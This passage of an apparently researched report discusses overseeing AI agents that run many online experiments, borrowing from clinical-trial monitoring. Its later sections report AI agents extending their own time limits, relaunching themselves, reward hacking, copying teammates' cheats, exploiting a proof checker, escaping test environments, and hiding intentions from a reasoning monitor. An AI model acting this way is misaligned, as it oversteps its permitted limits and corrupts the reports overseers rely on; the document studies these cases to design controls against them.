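False findings do more damage when an agent builds each experiment on the last. An agent that designs a follow-up to each of 2,500 successes will base 900 of the follow-ups on false findings. Even if none of those 900 works, about 45 will appear to, and the agent will take them as confirmation. If 36% of successes are false at every step, a chain of five successes has about an 11% chance (0.64<sup>5</sup>) of containing no false ones. Lindon argues that such errors, if uncorrected, steer an agent toward ideas based on noise.

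The traditional remedy is to limit the chance of even one false positive. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) calculates that this chance exceeds 64% for 20 tests of useless ideas and 99% for 100. To keep it below 5% for 20,000 tests, the company would have to set the significance threshold for each test at 5% divided by 20,000, and it would then detect only about 2% of the real benefits. Companies that can tolerate a few mistakes do better to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of declared successes that are false.

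Repeating every success on new users is a simple way to lower that share. Kohavi and colleagues describe search teams that do this and get credit only for the effect in the second run, since the first may be exaggerated. In the example, the company would rerun 2,500 experiments and confirm 1,280 real successes and 45 false ones, so only 3.4% of the confirmed successes would be false. This works less well if good ideas are rarer than the company thinks, and few people can know what percentage of a new agent's ideas work. If only 1% worked, 28% of the confirmed successes would still be false.

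### Limiting false discoveries as ideas arrive

Online control of the false discovery rate doesn't require knowing how many ideas work. "Online" means that ideas arrive one after another and nobody knows what the later ones will be. *Always-On Experimentation* (Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step version for experiments in which treatments constantly come and go.

1. The company chooses the highest false discovery rate it will accept, say 5%.
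2. It gives each future idea a weight, in order of arrival, so that the weights add up to no more than 1.
3. When a new idea starts, its permitted false positive rate is 5% × its weight × (the number of successes declared so far + 1).
4. The company tests the idea with an e-process, the running bet described in the section on interim analyses, and declares success if the evidence reaches 1 divided by that rate.

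Suppose an agent may test up to 1,000 ideas in a quarter and each has a weight of 1/1,000.

| Successes declared before the idea starts | Permitted false positive rate | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005% | 20,000 |
| 9 | 0.05% | 2,000 |
| 99 | 0.5% | 200 |

Reaching a threshold of 20,000 takes only about 3.3 times as much data as reaching 20, because the evidence for a real effect grows roughly exponentially as data accumulate.

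The rule works because each false success is a smaller share of the total when there are many successes. Suppose a useless idea starts after D successes. If the test wrongly declares it a success, there will be at least D + 1 successes in total, so it makes up at most 1/(D + 1) of them. The chance of this mistake is at most 5% × weight × (D + 1). Multiplying the two gives an average share of at most 5% × weight for that idea. Since the weights add up to 1, useless ideas make up at most 5% of the successes on average.

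Sandoval and colleagues tried the method on data from Upworthy, a website that tested headlines on its readers between 2013 and 2015. They combined each month's tests into one continuous experiment with 634 treatments on average. The false discovery rate stayed below 5%, but was about ten times higher when they tested without a correction. The method found about 1,900 real effects over 18 months, within 30% of what someone who knew the true effects could have found. It found fewer when it didn't raise the permitted rate after each success.

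The guarantee assumes that the company assigns users at random, that the users are independent draws from one population, and that decisions to add or drop a treatment depend only on past data. So an agent can choose its next idea based on everything it has seen, but it must count every idea it tests, including those it abandons. If it tried 50 versions without recording them and entered only the best, the calculation would be invalid.

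An agent could also exploit the reward for success by declaring ten trivial variations of an improvement it already knows to work. This would make the thresholds for its next ideas up to 11 times easier. Someone other than the agent should decide which ideas count as new.

Older methods make stronger assumptions. *Online error control for platform trials* (2022), a paper on medical trials that add and drop treatments, explains one called LORD. Each test uses up some of the allowed error, and each discovery restores some. LORD's guarantee requires independent p-values (a p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect). P-values from experiments that share users often aren't independent.

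### Judging a batch with e-BH

Sometimes a company must judge a batch of results together. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) introduced the e-BH procedure, which ranks the results from the strongest evidence to the weakest. With K results and a permitted false discovery rate of α, the result ranked k needs evidence of at least K/(kα). The company finds the lowest-ranked result that meets the requirement for its rank, then declares that result and everything above it a success.

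Suppose ten experiments have ended and α is 5%, so the requirement is 200 divided by the rank.

| Rank | Evidence | Required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 200 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 67 |
| 4 | 52 | 50 |
| 5 | 30 | 40 |
| 6 | 8 | 33 |

The other four experiments have evidence below 8 and also fall short. The fourth-ranked experiment is the lowest that passes, so the company declares four successes. These include the top experiment, even though its evidence of 150 would not have been enough on its own.

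The reasoning resembles that for online control. Each false success in a list of k makes up 1/k of the list. It must have evidence of at least 200/k to be listed, so 1/k is at most its evidence divided by 200. A useless idea's evidence averages at most 1, so it adds at most 1/200 to the false share on average, and ten useless ideas add at most 5%. These averages can be added however the experiments are related, so e-BH allows any dependence between them. The older Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which uses p-values, requires the p-values to be independent or related in a particular way.

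Companies may look at the data before deciding when to apply e-BH, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains. But each experiment's evidence must be valid, and K must count the failures. If the agent submitted only its best four results, K would be 4 and the fourth would need evidence of only 20.

Neither method limits the number of harms that a company misses. A false discovery rate counts a useless button colour and a dangerous change to payments equally, and it covers only ideas that someone has declared successful. Guardrails need their own thresholds, and these also produce more false alarms as the number of experiments grows. The shop's rule for failed payments allowed a harmless page up to a 10% chance of a false alarm. With 20,000 harmless experiments a year, it could raise 2,000 false alarms, or more than five a day.

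### Experiments that interfere with each other

Clinical trials mostly recruit different patients, but online experiments usually share users. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes another system for recommending content, in which each agent-designed change was tested on 10% of real traffic, with a comparison group of the same size. At that size, only five experiments could run at once on separate users. To run more, Kohavi and colleagues expose a single visitor to tens of experiments, and Larsen and colleagues say the number can reach hundreds.

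Experiments can usually share users safely. If the platform assigns users to each experiment independently, both groups in one experiment contain about the same share of people from every other experiment. The comparison between the groups is fair, but it measures the change's effect under the current mix of experiments. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026) notes that a measured effect can switch from positive to negative when that mix changes.

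Kohavi and colleagues give the example of two experiments on a shopping page that each add a line of text above the buy button. Either line alone is harmless, but together they push the button off the bottom of the screen, and fewer people add the product to their carts.

Suppose 5% of visitors buy something when they see neither extra line or only one, and 4% do when they see both. If each experiment shows its line to 5% of visitors, as the AWS design does, only one in 20 of those who see the first line will also see the second. The average purchase rate among those who see the first line will be 4.95%, and the shop would need about three million visitors per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Both lines may therefore pass their tests, and the shop would lose a fifth of its sales when it showed both to everyone.

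Platforms have two main defences. The first is to separate experiments that change the same thing. Developers declare which settings an experiment will alter, and the software never puts a user in two experiments that alter the same setting. Of the 268 rejections of AgentX's ideas, 64.7% occurred because another experiment already held the setting. *AgentX* treats these as lost ideas and proposes checking for conflicts before the agent starts to brainstorm. That would save effort, but the rejections also show the safeguard preventing conflicts. It only catches conflicts over declared settings, so it could miss one between two lines of text in different parts of a page, which may not share a setting.

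The second defence is to test for interactions. *K-Anonymous A/B Testing* (2025) describes a check that fits two models to the data. One adds up the separate effects of two changes, and the other also includes an effect for the combination. If the second fits much better, the changes probably interact. Some companies test every pair of experiments each night. With 1,000 experiments running, there are 499,500 pairs, so a 5% test would raise almost 25,000 false alarms a night. e-BH is a suitable correction because it allows for the dependence between tests that share users. Testing every group of three is not feasible, because there are 166 million of them.

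*Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026) separates collisions, which break the product for the user, from interactions that only distort the estimates. A company can correct a distorted estimate afterwards, but it has to prevent collisions by giving the experiments different users or running them one after the other.

Kohavi and colleagues say that unexpected interactions between overlapping experiments are rare and that engineers usually solve them by fixing the software. But *Synthesizing Evidence* (2025) uses data from a large short-video platform where researchers found such interactions. Interactions may become more common if many copies of one agent try to raise the same measure on the same page, since they are likely to have similar ideas. The safest response is to launch successful changes one at a time, each in stages, so that the combination is tested too.

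Shared machines can hide a problem. Two changes might each use a little more of a server's memory and crash it only when both are running. If the old version of the site runs on the same server, it crashes too, so comparing it with the new versions shows no difference. Guardrails should also include the total number of crashes, and risky changes should run on separate machines.

### Harm that adds up

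A company can keep every experiment within its limit and still cause more total harm than it would accept. If each of 1,000 experiments is allowed to cause ten failed payments, together they may cause 10,000. The harm can also add up for individual customers. A customer who takes part in 20 experiments, each with an independent 1% chance of locking them out, has about an 18% chance of being locked out at least once.

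Small permanent losses are the hardest to notice. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examines changes at Meta that are not meant to improve anything for users, such as moving code to a new system. Most platforms approve such a change if the experiment finds no significant effect. This rule favors poor experiments, because a small test often misses real harm. Alcain and colleagues propose calculating the expected loss instead, which is the probability that the change does harm multiplied by the average size of that harm. When the estimated effect is zero, the expected loss is about 0.4 times the standard error. If two changes both have an estimated effect of zero, the usual rule approves both, but the expected loss is 0.04% for a change measured with a standard error of 0.1% and 0.4% for one measured with a standard error of 1%.

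They also warn that teams may keep trying new versions until one passes by luck, which gradually makes the measure less reliable. An agent can try many more versions than a team can.

Suppose 100 approved changes each reduce a shop's purchases by 0.1%. If 5% of visitors normally buy something, detecting any one of these losses would take about 300 million visitors per version. Together the changes reduce purchases by 9.5%, and detecting that loss would take about 34,000 visitors per version. The shop can measure the combined loss by extending the holdout described in the previous section to cover every change.

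Such a long comparison also catches harms that many short experiments would all miss. Sigerson and colleagues describe a group of Facebook users for whom the company switched off some filters against clickbait and other poor content. After a month they were more active than other users, but after two years they were less active. An agent that judged each filter by a short test might remove them all. The experts at the workshop considered such reversals rare. They cite a Netflix study of 200 experiments in which the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. At that rate, a company that runs 20,000 experiments a year would make 1,000 decisions that a longer test would change.

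### Program-wide committees and shared budgets

Medicine's nearest equivalent is a DMC that oversees every trial of a drug, though FDA's draft guidance says most committees are responsible for only one trial. Suppose a sponsor runs five trials with 1,000 patients on the drug in each, and the drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000. If each trial had its own committee, each committee would see about one case and might dismiss it as chance. A single committee overseeing all five trials would see about five cases on the drug and perhaps none on placebo.

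A committee can add up cases of harm across a drug program's trials because the trials test the same drug. But an agent's experiments may have little in common, so someone has to decide which harms to add together.

One way to do this is a shared harm budget, a limit on the total harm that an agent's experiments may cause in a given period. Suppose the shop allows 200 extra failed payments a month. Before each experiment, software reserves the most failures that its first stage could plausibly cause. If that is ten, no more than 20 experiments can start at once. If an experiment causes only one failure, the software counts it against the budget and releases the other nine once any delayed harm has had time to appear. When nothing is left, the agent can't start another experiment until the next month. The agent can't get around the limit by splitting one large experiment into ten small ones,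 because the software adds up the harm from all of them.

Researchers have already built parts of this. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (2023) sets a budget for one experiment and adjusts the size of each stage to stay within it. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (Ponte and Ferecatu, 2026) sets one for a whole company. This budget limits the risk that outside trackers will guess visitors' interests from what a website shows those visitors, and the company divides it among its experiments. In simulations based on 78 experiments, giving more of the budget to those that gained most from it produced better results than simpler ways of dividing the same total.

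Privacy risk is unusually easy to budget because there is a formula for it. Failed payments, misleading messages and injuries have no common unit, so each kind of harm needs a separate limit. The limit for serious injuries should be zero, and a single case should pause every experiment that might share its cause.

AgentX does nearly the opposite. It combines several business measures into one score, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another. It blocks changes that cause severe deterioration, but a change that does moderate damage can go ahead after a special review if its benefit is large enough. This prevents needless vetoes. But the users who lose may not be the ones who gain, and a long series of exceptions can do a lot of harm, even if each one is reasonable, unless someone tracks their combined effect.

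### What should people review?

Kohavi and colleagues report that data scientists took part in only a small share of experiments, for example under 5%. People can't examine everything closely, so a company has to choose what they will look at. The table compares some options for reviewing 20,000 experiments a year. It assumes a reviewer who spends two hours on an experiment recognizes 90% of serious dangers, and one who spends five minutes recognizes 30%. It also assumes software can pick out the riskiest 5% of experiments, which contain 80% of the seriously harmful ones. These percentages are illustrations, and a company would have to measure its own.

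| What people review | Reviews a year | Hours a year | Chance of missing a given serious case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every experiment, for two hours | 20,000 | 40,000 | 10% |
| Every experiment, for five minutes | 20,000 | 1,667 | 70% |
| A random 2%, for two hours | 400 | 800 | 98% |
| The riskiest 5%, for two hours | 1,000 | 2,000 | 28% |

Carefully reviewing every experiment would take about 27 full-time reviewers, and ten times as many at a company with 200,000 experiments. A hurried review of every experiment takes almost as much reviewer time as a careful review of the riskiest 5%, and it misses far more problems.

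A small random sample will probably miss rare dangers. If five of the 20,000 experiments were seriously harmful, a 2% sample (400 experiments) would miss all five about 90% of the time. Sampling is good for finding common faults. If an agent wrongly discarded data in one experiment in 20, the sample would contain about 20 examples. If the reviewers found no such fault in the sample, they could be fairly confident that it affected fewer than 0.75% of all the experiments, but that could still mean nearly 150 experiments.

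Review by risk tier depends on sorting the experiments correctly. Software should sort them by what they involve, such as payments, health information or actions that nobody can undo, and by how many people they reach. The agent's own description is a poor guide because it could present a change to the wording of a loan offer as a simple text edit. A company can test the sorting by including proposals it knows are dangerous, just as it can test an AI reviewer.

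AgentX's review of ideas provides little evidence about how well people catch dangers. Only 1.2% of the rejections, or about three ideas, were in the category that included weak hypotheses and risks to guardrails. The true number may be higher, because the developers counted each rejection under one reason and conflicts over settings took precedence.

People can also review the agent's general policy, meaning its instructions, tools, permitted changes and halting rules. One review covers thousands of experiments and is the best chance to catch a fault that would affect all of them. But it can't catch a dangerous idea that the policy allows and nobody foresaw. The review also stops being valid when the policy changes, which may happen often because AgentX includes a process for rewriting its agents' instructions.

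Alcain and colleagues combine a general policy with risk tiers. A central board decides how much expected loss the company will accept, and software applies the limits to every launch. In their trial, an expected loss above 1% blocked a change, one between 0.3% and 1% sent it to people for review, and anything smaller could launch. They chose the limits to match 17 past decisions by experts. On decisions it had not seen, the method agreed with all 14 approvals but caught only two of the three changes that experts had blocked. That is too few cases to rely on, but the division of work is sensible.

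A standing team like the one suggested earlier for the shop could supervise an agent that runs thousands of experiments by reviewing the policy, the alarms and a random sample of the experiments. The team should also examine the riskiest experiments individually, review the policy again after every important change and watch the totals, as a program-wide DMC does. It needs the power to pause all of the agent's experiments at once.

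## When the experimenter may not follow the protocol

The power to pause all of an agent's experiments is of little use if the agent can keep them running, or if its supervisors rely on records that the agent writes. Clinical trials mostly avoid this problem because the main suspected danger is the treatment. The experimenter is assumed to follow the protocol, apart from mistakes and occasional misconduct that inspection can find (the seventh assumption listed at the start). Sponsors still check their investigators because a few invent data.

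### How trials check their investigators

Investigators copy each patient's results onto case report forms for the sponsor. Site monitors compare these forms with source records, such as hospital notes and laboratory printouts. If a patient's blood pressure is 140 on the form but 180 in the notes, the monitor asks for an explanation. The FDA wants monitors to pay particular attention to adverse events, which are easy to leave out.

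Visiting every hospital is expensive. Kirkwood and Hackshaw (2011), in *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials*, saw little evidence that the visits were worthwhile, and wrote programs to check the data at one central office. They flag readings that end in certain digits too often, visits dated on weekends or holidays, and patients whose results are too much alike. The endpoint committees described earlier are another safeguard, because their members don't know which treatment a patient received and so can't favour it.

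When a sponsor suspects fraud at a trial site, it can send auditors. Knott, Henderson and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating possible fraudulent activity at a research site*, advise sending two promptly, without revealing what prompted the visit. The auditors interview staff one at a time, with one asking questions and the other acting as witness. They also check whether the patients existed, agreed to take part and received the right treatment. According to *Investigator Responsibilities in Clinical Research*, the FDA can respond to misconduct by publishing a warning letter, banning the investigator from future trials or starting a criminal investigation.

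### A fraud in a stroke trial

The Second European Stroke Prevention Study ran from 1989 to 1995 and tested the drugs aspirin and dipyridamole in 7,040 patients at 60 centres. One centre enrolled 438 of them. *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2021) describes how the trial's organizers found that this centre's data were false.

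Inconsistencies in the centre's forms made the organizers suspicious, and in June 1992 they examined its data in detail. Blood pressure hardly varied, patients reported very few adverse events, and each patient returned nearly the same number of unused capsules. An audit followed in January 1993. In June 1993, tests of the patients' blood found drug levels that didn't fit the prescribed doses. Later tests indicated that all of the centre's samples were mixtures of blood from a few people. Most of the patients were real and had the disease, but they had never received the trial drugs. A court eventually convicted the investigator.

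Years later, de Viron and colleagues ran 838 statistical tests on each centre's data. The analyst didn't know which centre had committed the fraud. Five of the 60 centres looked unusual, and the fraudulent one ranked second. The most unusual centre had an innocent explanation, since its patients were older and sicker than the rest. Auditors can therefore use a statistical search to decide where to look, but not to prove fraud.

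The same tests would have flagged the fraudulent centre in May 1991, when it had enrolled fewer than half of its patients. That was 13 months before the organizers' own statistical check. The result may be optimistic, because the researchers ran the tests on the trial's cleaned-up final data. Several of them also work for a company that sells software for such tests.

### When the agent also keeps the records

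The investigator in the stroke trial could falsify forms and tamper with blood samples, but other people tested the blood and compared the investigator's centre with 59 others. An agent may write the code that measures the outcome, keep the log and be responsible for stopping the experiment. A supervisor who checks the agent's report against its log can therefore find that they agree even though both are wrong.

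Statistical searches are also less useful with AI agents. They find a bad centre because it differs from the rest, and de Viron and colleagues warn that such searches may miss a problem that affects more than 20% of the data. If copies of one agent run every experiment, the same fault could affect all the data. People also find it hard to invent numbers that vary naturally, but software can generate them easily. An agent has no career to lose, so any penalty falls on the company that deployed it.

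An early example is the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI and researchers at two universities built to automate machine learning research. It wrote and ran its own experiments under a time limit, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) gives as two hours. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when experiments took too long, the system sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote code that kept relaunching the system until a person had to step in.

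Nothing in this account suggests that the agent was trying to deceive anyone. The agent could edit the code that set the limit, and doing so was an easy way to finish the experiment. The developers admitted that they had put few barriers around the agent's code, and *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) repeats the admission two years later.

The simplest remedy, telling the agent to obey the rules, did not come close to stopping reward hacking in a test by METR. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the way the work is graded. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, describes the test. With the original instructions, METR saw reward hacking in 80% of attempts. The rate was still 80% when the instructions added "Please do not cheat", 95% when they asked for only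 the methods that the task's designer probably intended, and 70% when they asked the agent not to reward hack. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

### A flawed measure is enough

An agent can produce a false result without deceiving anyone if it searches hard for a high score on a flawed measure. Guarding against agents as if they were dishonest investigators can therefore be reasonable, even though most probably aren't deceptive.

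Suppose the shop's agent writes new versions of the checkout page and keeps the one with the highest recorded purchase rate. By accident, 1% of its versions contain a bug that deletes the records of a tenth of the visitors who leave without buying. The true purchase rate on these pages is still 5%, but the recorded rate is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 5.5%

which is exactly the shop's goal. If no real improvement raises purchases that much, and the shop has enough visitors to measure the rates accurately, the agent will choose a page with the bug whenever it has written one. The chance of this is about 10% if it writes ten versions, 63% if it writes 100 and 99% if it writes 500. The agent never intends to mislead anyone, yet the more it searches, the more likely it is to choose a false success.

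The conventional machine-learning model in Google's aptamer project made this kind of mistake when it learned to favour sticky strands. MIRI describes a stranger case, in which a feedback loop in training made several OpenAI models fixate on creatures such as goblins. Few people would call either case deception.

The objection does matter when supervisors decide how to look for problems. If an agent exploits a flaw openly, a reviewer can find the evidence in its code, but an agent that concealed its work would be harder to catch. Limits and measurements that the agent doesn't control help in both cases, because they work regardless of why it breaks a rule.

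### How cheating spreads through a team

Agents that work in teams can also learn to cheat from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. Its instructions were not to write code just to pass a test, and to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or point out that the test was wrong.

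Agents in a team could also read a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted. Software usually marked each submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one, and rejected otherwise. The table gives results for the model that Vaid tested most.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The task alone | 7% |
| The task, and a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
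| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, and a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, and the same warning | 20% |

The cheating rate rose from 7% among agents working alone to 94% among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. The teammate's example wasn't the only cause, because the team's instructions also explained how the software accepted code. A separate experiment kept those instructions the same and added one accepted cheat to the record, which still raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

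Cheating also spread when nobody had approved it. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the code of six neighbours, without labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The models differed greatly. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for another OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a company can't assume that a Claude model will be immune.

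The experiments don't show how often agents cheat in practice. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of the agents were copies of one model. But a flawed automatic check is an ordinary mistake, and so is a shared record where whatever passed the check is listed as good work.

A similar problem arose without a planted cheater at Google DeepMind, where researchers set 100 agents to work on 71 unproved mathematical statements. According to the technology site tbreak, one agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and false solutions spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes. Other agents examined the false proofs, warned their peers and filed complaints. In the post *A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms*, skybrian points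 out that nobody was monitoring them.

Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that individually safe agents often aren't safe as a group. Supervisors therefore need to test agents both alone and in teams where each agent can see the others' graded work.

They also need to separate the log from the agents' shared workspace. Reviewers should see every attempt, including the cheats, but the agents should see only work that has passed a check they can't inspect. Vaid recommends hidden tests before any work is accepted, but hasn't tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops cheating from spreading. Agents still need to know which experiments caused harm, so the workspace could describe the harm without including the code.

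Warnings from honest agents should go to a person or program that can act on them at once. In Vaid's experiments, warnings worked much better before the software had accepted a cheat than afterwards. When supervisors find a cheat, they should pause every agent that could have read it, not only the one that wrote it.

Restarting the agents in new conversations may also help. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when given a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

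### The European response

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had left test environments and hacked other organizations, in OpenAI's case to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*). The European Commission has led the regulatory response. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, examine models and order companies to reduce risks (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

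The Commission sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies in August, as Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The office asks companies about security, outside evaluation, how they monitor the use of their models, and whether the models run in environments they can't break out of.

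On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still studying the two companies' replies and could open formal investigations in December or January. But the Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

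Drug trials don't have this gap, because the FDA regulates the research itself, before anyone can sell the drug. If the lawyers are right, a developer's own experiments with its agents could fall outside the Act even when they harm other people. Even a successful investigation would come months after the experiment had ended, so the people who run agents need controls that work while the experiment is running.

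### Limits the agent can't change

The AI Scientist could try to extend its time limit because the limit was in its own code. A separate program should enforce the limits on time, spending and the number of people or samples exposed, and the agent should have no permission to change that program. The agent can still have some freedom within those limits. For example, *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes agents that run studies with human participants, and its coding agent adjusts its own time limit up to a fixed maximum. Any copies the agent starts must count toward the same limits, or each copy could use the full allowance.

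Stopping the experiment shouldn't depend on the agent, either. The shop's flag service could accept the agent's changes only while a permission is valid. The permission would expire after 15 minutes unless monitoring software renewed it, which it would do as long as the guardrail data were complete and normal. If the agent ignored an order to stop, or the monitoring software itself failed, the permission would expire and visitors would get the old page. In a laboratory where a sudden halt is dangerous, the expiry would instead trigger the safe condition the designers chose beforehand.

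### Records the agent can't edit

The previous sections recommended that instruments and payment systems send their data straight to storage the agent can't change. The agent also needs to log its own decisions, because no instrument can record them. To make later changes to this log detectable, software can add to each entry a short code calculated from the previous entry. If anyone alters an old entry, the code calculated from it will no longer match the one stored in the next entry. Someone outside the system also has to keep a copy of the latest code, so that nobody can rewrite the whole log unnoticed.

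This doesn't prevent the agent from writing something false in the first place. Supervisors should therefore compare its log with the independent data, as site monitors compare forms with hospital notes. If the agent's log lists 30 failed payments and the payment provider's records list 45, the supervisors should pause the experiment until they can explain the difference.

### Measures the agent can't see or change

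Designers can nearly always prevent an agent from changing the code that measures its success. Hiding the result is harder, because an agent trying to increase purchases needs to know how many there were. The shop can show the agent the purchase rate while supervisors also watch refunds, complaints and the share of visitors missing from the records, without telling the agent which of these they check. A page that raises purchases by confusing customers would probably do badly on the hidden measures.

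A hidden measure becomes less useful each time the agent learns the result. Suppose a hidden check wrongly passes 10% of bad pages. If the agent submits ten bad pages and sees each result, at least one has about a 65% chance of passing, even if the agent learns nothing from the failures. The shop should therefore limit the number of submissions and count the failed ones.

Hidden tests may not catch much by themselves. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting reward hacking in programming tasks. A language model that read the code was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests improved detection only slightly. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments also approved only one of 172 cheats. But neither study involved customers or laboratory samples, where the code may look correct although the measurement is wrong, so a company should probably use both hidden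 tests and an AI reviewer.

Developers should not train agents on the verdicts of a monitor they use to catch cheating. Vaid cites research in which a monitor read a model's reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's judgment part of the training reward, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

### Separate confirmation

Excluding the fraudulent centre barely changed the stroke trial's findings, because 59 other centres had tested the same drugs. An agent's result usually has no such support. Someone else should run the confirmatory test described earlier, using separate measuring code, before a company releases a change to everyone or lets agents base many later experiments on a finding. If copies of the same agent run the test with the original code, they may only repeat any error in the first result.

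An engineer outside the product team could test the new checkout page by having the flag service show some new visitors the old page and others the new one for two weeks, and counting purchases from the payment provider's records. The agent would have no access to the test until it was over.

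## People who never enrolled: consent and ethics review

The visitors in that confirmatory test would not know that they were part of an experiment. Patients in a drug trial normally know, because before a DMC starts work, an ethics committee has weighed the risks and approved the trial, and the patients have heard about the risks and agreed to take part. This prior review and consent is the eighth assumption listed at the start, and it usually fails when a company runs an agent on a live service.

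Consent, ethics review and monitoring can't replace one another. The TGN1412 volunteers had agreed to take part, but researchers still gave them the infusions too close together. A desperate patient might accept almost any risk, so an ethics committee first has to decide whether anyone should offer it. Monitoring showed that the heart-rhythm drugs were deadly, which ethics review couldn't have done. But if a hospital secretly enrolled patients in the heart-drug trial, they would have lost their chance to refuse, even if the DMC found that the drug was saving lives.

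### Emergency research without consent

Doctors can't ask an unconscious patient for consent. The eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, the current text of a US rule from 1996, allows an ethics committee to approve a trial in such patients under strict conditions. The patients' lives must be in danger, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and there must be no time to get consent from a patient's legal representative before treatment starts. The trial must also offer the patients themselves a prospect of benefit, and it must be impractical to run without the exception.

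The rule also requires researchers to consult the communities where the trial will take place, publish its risks beforehand and its results afterwards, and try to reach a relative in time for the relative to object. Researchers must tell patients or their families about the trial as early as possible and let them end the patient's participation. The trial must also have an independent DMC, and this is the only kind of trial for which US federal rules require one. FDA's *Exception from Informed Consent Requirements for Emergency Research* (2011) allows the sponsor to use an existing committee.

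One trial under this rule tested PolyHeme, a blood substitute, in patients who were bleeding heavily. Relias Media's *You can't do emergency research in a vacuum* reports that the investigators held community meetings, advertised in English and Spanish, and gave a "no participation" bracelet to anyone who asked for one. About 13% of the patients assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with about 10% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. People who missed the advertisements had no real opportunity to refuse that risk.

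Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E*, a guide for researchers, describes the consultation as the community in essence giving its consent. That overstates the community's role, because the rule lets the community give its views but not veto the study. The DMC doesn't replace consent either, since researchers must still seek consent whenever they can. A shop couldn't use this exception to test a new checkout page, but it could copy some of the protections, such as telling people about the experiment before and after it runs.

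### Who bears the cost of exploration?

Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring or Exploiting?*, asked what obligations arise when software experiments on people. Such software can exploit, by giving a user the option that has worked best so far, or explore, by trying a less certain option to learn about it. Exploring may help later users but leave the current one worse off.

Bird and colleagues applied three principles from research ethics: protect users' autonomy, minimize their risk and distribute the risk fairly. They thought this was urgent because autonomous experiments could affect transport and healthcare, on which large populations depend. They also warned that some common remedies might not work on such systems. Microsoft's page for the project behind the paper, *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016), said there had been very little public debate about how these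 experiments affect people. Users who don't know about an experiment can't object to it or connect a bad result with it.

Suppose a navigation app sends 1,000 drivers down an unfamiliar road to see whether it is faster. They lose ten minutes each, but the app learns enough to save 100,000 later drivers one minute each. The net saving is 90,000 minutes, but the first 1,000 drivers are still worse off. If only drivers from one district would plausibly take that road, the people who live there lose all of that time.

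Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018) proved in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* that a minority can lose because a majority uses the same service. They measured the loss as the benefit the minority missed by not always getting the best choice. In an example based on driving directions, this loss stayed below a fixed amount when a standard algorithm served the minority alone. When the algorithm served everyone, the minority's loss grew with the square root of the number of users, so 100 times as many users meant about ten times the loss.

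In a slightly different version of the example, the majority's presence helps the minority instead, and no algorithm can guarantee the better outcome in every case. The problem nearly disappears if users' circumstances vary enough and the algorithm always picks the option that currently looks best. Unfair exploration should therefore be measured in each system, and an average over all users would hide it.

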